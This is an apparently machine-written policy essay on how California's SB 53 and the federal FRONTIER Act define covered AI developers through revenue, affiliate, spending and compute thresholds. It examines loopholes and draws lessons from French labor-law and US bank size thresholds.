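SB 53 does say this for revenue. Its text, as reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research site, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. A court deciding what control means might borrow from California's Corporations Code, which generally defines it as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. That definition is sensible, but a minority investor can't tell from it how much influence counts as control.

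Google DeepMind is the easy case because Alphabet owns all of it through Google. Alphabet's sales therefore count no matter how the group divides its AI work among subsidiaries.

xAI is almost as easy. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and SpaceX's revenue counts whether xAI remains a subsidiary or becomes part of its parent. The two may have been affiliates even before the deal. Elon Musk ran both, and if he also controlled both, they were under common control. A full merger would raise a different question, which is whether SpaceX "has trained" the models that xAI built earlier. The surviving company in a merger normally takes on the other's obligations, and the next large training run would settle the matter anyway.

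Anthropic is a harder case. It went public on November 19, 2026, and its two big investors, Amazon and Google, also rent it chips, resell its models and sell competing AI (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Amazon was to hold 14.7 percent of the stock and Google 13.7 percent, generally without votes, while an entity called Founder LLC was to hold 50.1 percent of the voting power (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon's and Google's shares gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer (Infobae, *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic*, 2026).

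On votes alone, neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic. The equity presumption in banking wouldn't change that, because it applies at a third of a company's equity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake at 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes into shares.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company can control a laboratory through influence alone. A company that supplies much of a laboratory's computing could have considerable power over its plans without holding any votes, depending on what the contracts allow. Whether that counts as control makes no difference for Anthropic, because its own revenue is far above $500 million. But it would determine whether a laboratory with the same ownership structure and no sales had to publish a safety framework.

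### Revenue adds up, but computing may not

The affiliate rule appears only in SB 53's definition of a *large* frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer counts only a person's own computing, so two unrelated companies can together produce a frontier model without either being covered. A corporate group could deliberately split computing among its companies to get the same result.

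Suppose a parent company has two subsidiaries. The first trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and transfers it to the second, which trains it further with another 6×10^25. The finished model took 1.3×10^26 operations, but neither subsidiary used more than 10^26. If a court treated each subsidiary as a separate person, no company in the group would be a frontier developer, even though the group had trained a frontier model, and the group's revenue would be irrelevant.

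A court might instead find that the parent directed both stages and was itself the developer. That seems the better result, but the legislature could remove the doubt by combining the computing that affiliates use on the same model. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has the same weakness because it combines affiliates' revenue and spending but not their computing.

A developer that SB 53 already covers could also start a new subsidiary for its smaller models. The original company would remain a frontier developer, but the subsidiary would not have trained a frontier model. Since most of the law's duties concern only frontier models, the main loss would be to the subsidiary's safety staff, who might lack the whistleblower protections that a frontier developer's staff have.

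### When somebody else does the training

A laboratory doesn't avoid SB 53 by renting computers, because it still uses the computing power and decides to train the model. The cloud company that owns the computers doesn't train the model, so supplying a large customer doesn't make it a frontier developer.

It is less clear whether a company can stay outside the rules by hiring a contractor to do the training. A company with $2 billion in revenue might write the specifications for a model and pay a ten-person firm to train it with 2×10^26 operations. The firm would have trained a frontier model, but the law also covers anyone who "initiated the training of" one. The client seems to fit those words, since the firm would not have trained the model without its order.

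But the phrase may mean something narrower. The definition also covers computing that a person "intends to use," which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of a developer partway through its own training run. The client could argue that "initiated" means starting the run yourself, and that only the contractor used the computing. If that argument succeeded, the only covered company would be a small firm in the basic tier, where SB 53's civil penalties don't apply.

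Ball avoids most of this problem by defining a developer as whoever determines the training objectives and "performs or directs" the training. The client in the example does both. A client that only asked for the best model $300 million could buy might still fall outside the definition, because the contractor would be choosing the objectives.

A spending trigger handles contractors better. Ball's draft counts contracted services as research spending, and the FRONTIER Act's broad definition would count them too. The drafters would still need to prevent double counting within a corporate group. If one subsidiary pays another $600 million for training, and the second spends that $600 million on computing, adding their accounts together gives $1.2 billion, even though the group has spent only $600 million. Consolidated accounts leave out payments between members of a group, and the statute could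 require the same.

### Buying a finished model

When a company buys a frontier developer's shares, the developer keeps that status and gains a new affiliate, so the buyer's revenue counts along with its own. A company that buys only the model's weights does not become a frontier developer through the purchase, because it has not trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one. The seller is still a frontier developer but no longer has the model. If the seller then closes down, nobody may have duties under SB 53 for a model that is still in use.

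Even if the buyer trains the model further, its own computing could stay below the threshold. For example, it could spend 5×10^25 operations improving a model that originally took 2×10^26.

New York's original RAISE Act would have passed the developer's responsibilities to anyone who bought the full rights to a model. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* describes Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, and similar state bills as extending developers' duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system. That would cover a buyer that retrained the model but not one that used it unchanged, so the New York rule is better for covering purchases.

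Neither rule covers a deal in which a company hires a laboratory's staff and licenses its technology without buying control, as Microsoft did with the startup Inflection AI in 2024. Such deals can have good commercial reasons, and the old laboratory continues to exist. A trigger based on research spending would at least count what the larger company then spent on its new team.

### Moving money past December 31

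Because California's test uses calendar-year revenue, a company that has earned $495 million by mid-December could postpone $10 million of work until January, stay below the $500 million threshold, and avoid the upper tier for the whole of the next year. It would have to delay the work itself and not just the invoice, because accountants generally record revenue when a company delivers what it sold. The delay is also hard to repeat, since the postponed work counts toward the following year's total and a growing company will soon pass $500 million anyway.

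Spending is easier to move, but the proposed triggers partly account for that. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, a payment moved from December to January counts as planned spending for the new year. The FRONTIER Act counts costs a company has incurred but not yet paid, and it recalculates monthly, so a short delay gains the company only about a month.

Selling a laboratory before the year ends could work better. Suppose a conglomerate spins off its AI laboratory in December 2027, and the laboratory has only $50 million in revenue of its own. SB 53 counts the revenue a developer had "together with its affiliates" in the preceding calendar year, but it doesn't specify whether that means its 2027 affiliates or its 2028 affiliates. If it means the 2028 affiliates, the laboratory leaves the upper tier in January with the same staff and models. The law could prevent this by counting every company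 that was an affiliate at any time during the period it measures.

### Would avoidance be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that these tests would work even better in AI than in other fields. Few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith attempts to evade the law should be particularly obvious.

A well-known developer probably couldn't restructure without being noticed. If OpenAI divided its research among five new companies, newspapers would report it. A secretive new laboratory that doesn't disclose its investors or budget might escape notice. Even when a structure is public, the law may not have an answer to it. Amazon and Google are known to hold large stakes in Anthropic, for example, but that doesn't settle what counts as control. An unusual structure also doesn't prove bad faith, since companies issue non-voting shares for many reasons unrelated to AI law.

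A clear definition would therefore do more than publicity to stop companies from avoiding the rules. The California Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. They can verify a voting threshold, such as 25 percent, more easily for a listed company, whose filings show who holds the votes, than for a private one. A regulator would need the power to ask private companies for their ownership records, and a controlling-influence test for arrangements that fall just below the threshold.

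Company triggers are still harder to avoid than thresholds based on training compute. To stay below a spending threshold, a company usually has to give up control of part of the business, do less research, or hide payments that suppliers and employees also have on record. A developer can stay below a compute threshold through a private engineering decision. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer that planned a run of 1.1×10^26 could stop at 9.9×10^25, giving up only a tenth of the computing. This would break no rule, and the model would probably be almost as capable. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a compute threshold encourages developers to get their models below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous." Disputes over which computing counts toward the threshold give developers more room to stay under it.

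For now, the incentive to restructure is probably weak, because complying with SB 53 burdens a large developer much less than giving up control of its research would. Requiring audits or emergency shutdowns would strengthen the incentive. But as long as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act keep their compute thresholds, a developer can avoid their requirements by training a slightly smaller model, so it has little reason to rearrange its ownership.

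## Do size thresholds distort competition or miss the real risk?

A company can also avoid a size threshold by not growing past it. If many firms do this, an unusual number end up just below the line, which economists call bunching. Critics also object that size is a poor guide to danger, and that it is unfair to treat developers of equally powerful models differently. Of these three objections, bunching has the best evidence but probably matters least for AI companies.

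### French firms with 49 employees

French labor law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council to represent its staff and give the council a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee and share profits with employees, and large layoffs become more expensive.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer at every size above that. A one-time cost would mainly distort the numbers near the threshold, so the shortage of larger firms suggested a cost that rises with each worker. The paper estimated this cost as equivalent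 to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

Firms with 49 employees were also more likely than slightly smaller or larger firms to have the same headcount the next year. About 12 percent did, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of those with 52. Productivity was unusually high among firms just below 50 employees, which suggests that some well-run firms had chosen not to expand.

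Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. In the second case, nearly all of the loss is the cost of obeying the rules, and only about 0.02 percent of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size. The estimates leave out benefits to society, such as savings in public health care if the safety committees prevent accidents.

Some of the bunching may not be real. Garicano and colleagues mainly used the headcount that each firm reported on its tax return. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the headcounts from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Many firms seem to have grown past 50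 without declaring it.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating could explain much, partly because France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with at least ten employees. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that inspectors had little reason to check this number, because neither a firm's taxes nor its legal duties formally depended on it. That explains the spike convincingly, but it doesn't settle whether the rules also make larger firms smaller, and Garicano and colleagues report similar cost estimates when they use payroll data.

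For AI, the dispute mostly shows why regulators need to verify companies' figures. Auditors already check revenue, so a developer would find it harder to misreport than an unchecked headcount. Research spending is easier to relabel, and a regulator that relied on companies' own figures could see a false spike in the number of companies spending just below $1 billion.

### US banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

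The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, imposed new rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These included annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe downturn, and a cap on debit card fees. Banks with at least $50 billion faced additional rules.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found that banks bunched below both thresholds after the act passed. It found no bunching before then, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, so banks were not simply drawn to round numbers.

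The profit a bank will give up to stay below a rule's size threshold shows how much it thinks the rule costs. Alvero and colleagues estimated that a bank that would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets would do equally well by shrinking to $10 billion or complying. Larger banks did better by complying. They put the cost of the rules that began at $10 billion at 0.41 percent of annual profits, and the cost of those that began at $50 billion at another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total was about $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

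Banks' estimates of the cost were usually much higher. Legislators should expect high estimates from AI companies too, since they also have a reason to exaggerate.

Other studies also found signs that banks avoid crossing size thresholds. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics, noted many anecdotes about banks that stayed below $10 billion or put off crossing it until they could do so through a big merger, and added some supporting evidence.

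### Would an AI company hold back its growth?

A French firm can stay below a size threshold by not hiring a 50th employee, and a bank can do so by turning away some deposits. Neither gives up much, but a fast-growing AI company would have to give up far more.

Suppose the heavier duties in California's SB 53 cost a developer $6 million a year, somewhat more than the estimate for a $50 billion bank, and the developer keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of revenue. Crossing the $500 million revenue threshold would then leave it worse off until its revenue reached $515 million, when it would keep $6 million of the extra $15 million, enough to cover compliance. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about 16 days, while a business growing by 3 percent a year would take a full year and so have a much stronger reason to stay just below the threshold.

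These figures are invented, and independent audits or mandatory testing could cost much more. If compliance cost $60 million, the range would extend to $650 million, but the fast-growing developer would still pass through it in less than five months. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $6 million in less than an hour. Investors in young AI companies also pay for growth, so a company that deliberately stopped growing would probably lose more in valuation than it saved on compliance.

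Bunching is more plausible among developers that grow slowly, and also at the compute threshold, where a developer can stop a training run slightly early without losing much. Researchers might never be able to confirm it, because only a handful of frontier developers are likely to have revenue anywhere near $500 million. Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks.

### What Silicon Valley Bank shows about size and danger

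A 2018 law raised Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for stricter bank supervision to $100 billion, and regulators then tailored the rules for banks above the new threshold (Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues, *Visual Memorandum*, 2019). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019), supporters thought the changes would match the rules more closely to each bank's risks. Opponents thought the added risk to the financial system outweighed the savings, which would mainly go to the banks.

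Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, which put it well above the new line but in the tier with the lightest rules for large banks. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. Another bank of the same size might have had neither problem, and a test based on total assets would not have distinguished between them.

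Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's own review, published that April. He put the blame first on the bank's directors and managers. He also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Barr thought the lighter rules and the less assertive style of supervision that came with them had made effective supervision harder.

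He found that the old, tougher rules would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented its failure, so he did not blame the collapse on the 2018 law alone.

Size thresholds can also lag behind a company's growth. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but because of averaging periods and transition rules, its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. California's revenue threshold has a similar delay.

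The case only partly supports the view that size is not the same as danger. A lower threshold, or one that took effect sooner, would have brought the bank under stricter rules earlier. The bank's supervisors also already knew about many of its problems, and coverage is of limited use if the regulator doesn't act on what it learns.

Revenue is a weaker guide to danger in AI than assets are in banking. A bank's assets give some idea of how much is at stake if it fails, but a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on how much its developer sells. Even in banking, the Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* reports, many economists think the danger comes from banks that are too interconnected or too complex to fail. Size is easy to apply and transparent, but it is a good substitute only if it tracks those qualities well.

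Dangerous activities can also move to firms that the rules don't cover. In banking, those firms are lenders outside the regulated system. *More on SB 53* warns that in AI, large buyers could outsource the regulated work to small, exempt developers.

One remedy is to let the regulator cover a company below the size threshold when there is specific evidence of danger, much as the European Commission can designate an AI model. The company should be able to appeal, because this power gives officials considerable discretion and makes the law less predictable.

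### Why use size at all?

Regulators have few people who understand frontier AI. An office with 20 technical staff could assign four to each of five companies. If the law covered 40 companies, each staff member would have to cover two, and would probably have time to read the companies' reports but not to check them.

Compliance is also a heavier burden for small companies, because much of the cost is fixed. The same $6 million would be 30 percent of revenue for a startup earning $20 million, 1.2 percent for a company earning $500 million, and 0.01 percent for one earning $60 billion. But revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A laboratory with no sales and $3 billion in the bank could cover the $6 million with 0.2 percent of its cash.

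Large companies also tend to have the most users, so a fault in one of their systems could disrupt far more of the economy. This is a good reason for stricter rules on reliability and security at the largest companies, but a weak reason to exempt a small company from reporting that its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Two opposite complaints about fairness

*More on SB 53* argues that California's revenue exemption contradicts the law's purpose. If legislators worry about what powerful models can do, they should worry about a startup's model too, since having few customers doesn't make it safer. The critique attributes the exemption to compromises State Senator Scott Wiener needed to build a coalition for the bill.

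This is a fair criticism of the exemption, but the critique argues that the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, so it isn't calling for California to regulate startups more heavily. It also acknowledges a practical case for the exemption, since heavy compliance costs could otherwise protect established companies from new competitors.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also thinks a revenue test can leave out the wrong companies, but he wants the law to cover them. He supports the FRONTIER Act but sees a loophole in its top tier, which includes only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A research company could spend well over $10 billion and stay out of that tier because it had not yet earned anything.

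King would let a company qualify by passing either test. That would cover the research company but bring back the conglomerate problem, since a retailer with $60 billion in annual sales would enter the top tier as soon as it trained one frontier model. Dropping only the revenue test would avoid that problem.

Others worry that regulation of any kind will help the companies already in the lead. Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy seeing frontier companies ask for the rules. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company can profit from a costly rule if it costs rivals more.

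OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued the same month that a federal framework should apply to a few well-resourced laboratories and reduce the concentration of power. Representative Scott Franklin has defended the FRONTIER Act's spending test in similar terms.

The two complaints call for opposite changes. If California gave startups the same duties as Google, the law would treat equally powerful models alike, but the fixed costs would burden startups most. Exempting startups protects competition but makes the law less consistent. The objection that regulation favors incumbents is therefore stronger against SB 1047, which had no test of company size, than against SB 53. It also applies to the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, where even startups face daily fines.

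Evidence from other industries is mixed on who gains from size thresholds. In their simulation of the Dodd-Frank rules, Alvero and colleagues found that the largest banks gained market share despite facing the strictest requirements, because medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the rules and fewer small banks entered the market. Garicano and colleagues found nearly the reverse in France, where small firms gained from lower wages while workers and large firms lost. Both results depend on models of what would have happened without the rules.

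Companies just below a size threshold may be harmed most by it. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that financial thresholds have sped up consolidation in several cases. An AI startup about to cross the threshold might likewise sell itself to a company that already has lawyers and auditors, which would remove a competitor without making any model safer.

A shortage of auditors could also favor established companies. If only three organizations were qualified to inspect a frontier developer, the leading laboratories could keep them busy all year while a newcomer waited. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which conducts studies for Congress, examine the market for auditors every year. These reviews should reveal a shortage but wouldn't increase the number of auditors.

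### Several tiers or one line?

A single threshold is easy to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls such tests objective and transparent, but warns that they can create "cliff" effects, in which a little growth brings many new duties at once. Tiered thresholds add those duties in smaller steps as a company grows.

The 2019 bank rules are a useful test because regulators replaced one large step with several smaller ones. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares banks before and after the change, using data from 2016 through 2023.

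| Asset threshold | What the 2019 rules did | Bunching just below it | Banks that grew past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Removed the threshold for large-bank rules | Decreased | Rate roughly doubled |
| $100 billion | Added stress tests by supervisors and liquidity requirements | Appeared | Four before, five after |
| $250 billion | Made stress tests more frequent and tightened liquidity requirements | Increased, but less clearly | Two before, four after |

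The numbers at the two higher thresholds are too small to support firm conclusions. Inflation and a surge in deposits during the pandemic also made banks larger, regardless of the rules. Still, it makes sense that bunching was stronger at $100 billion, where banks took on new kinds of duties, than at $250 billion, where existing duties mostly became stricter. Tiers can reduce the incentive to stay below each threshold, though they don't eliminate it.

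In the earlier example, suppose the law replaced the single $6 million compliance cost at $500 million in revenue with added costs of $2 million each at $100 million, $500 million and $2 billion. A company that kept 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue would give up at most $5 million in revenue to stay below any one threshold, compared with $15 million before. If companies were spread evenly around all three thresholds, the total revenue lost to bunching would fall by two-thirds, because fewer companies would hold back at each threshold and each would give up less. The disadvantage is that companies earning between $100 million and $500 million would now have to pay for some compliance.

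California's law has two tiers, but most of its demanding duties and all of its civil penalties begin at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act divides duties more gradually. King compares its two kinds of outside review to grading an essay. An audit is like checking that the student answered the question, while verification is like judging whether the argument is sound, which takes much longer.

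More tiers also mean more thresholds that can go out of date and more disputes about which side of a line a company is on. Silicon Valley Bank failed under a tiered system that had been slow to apply stricter rules as it grew. An AI law with tiers would need to recalculate a developer's status often, as the FRONTIER Act would every month, and keep grace periods between tiers short.
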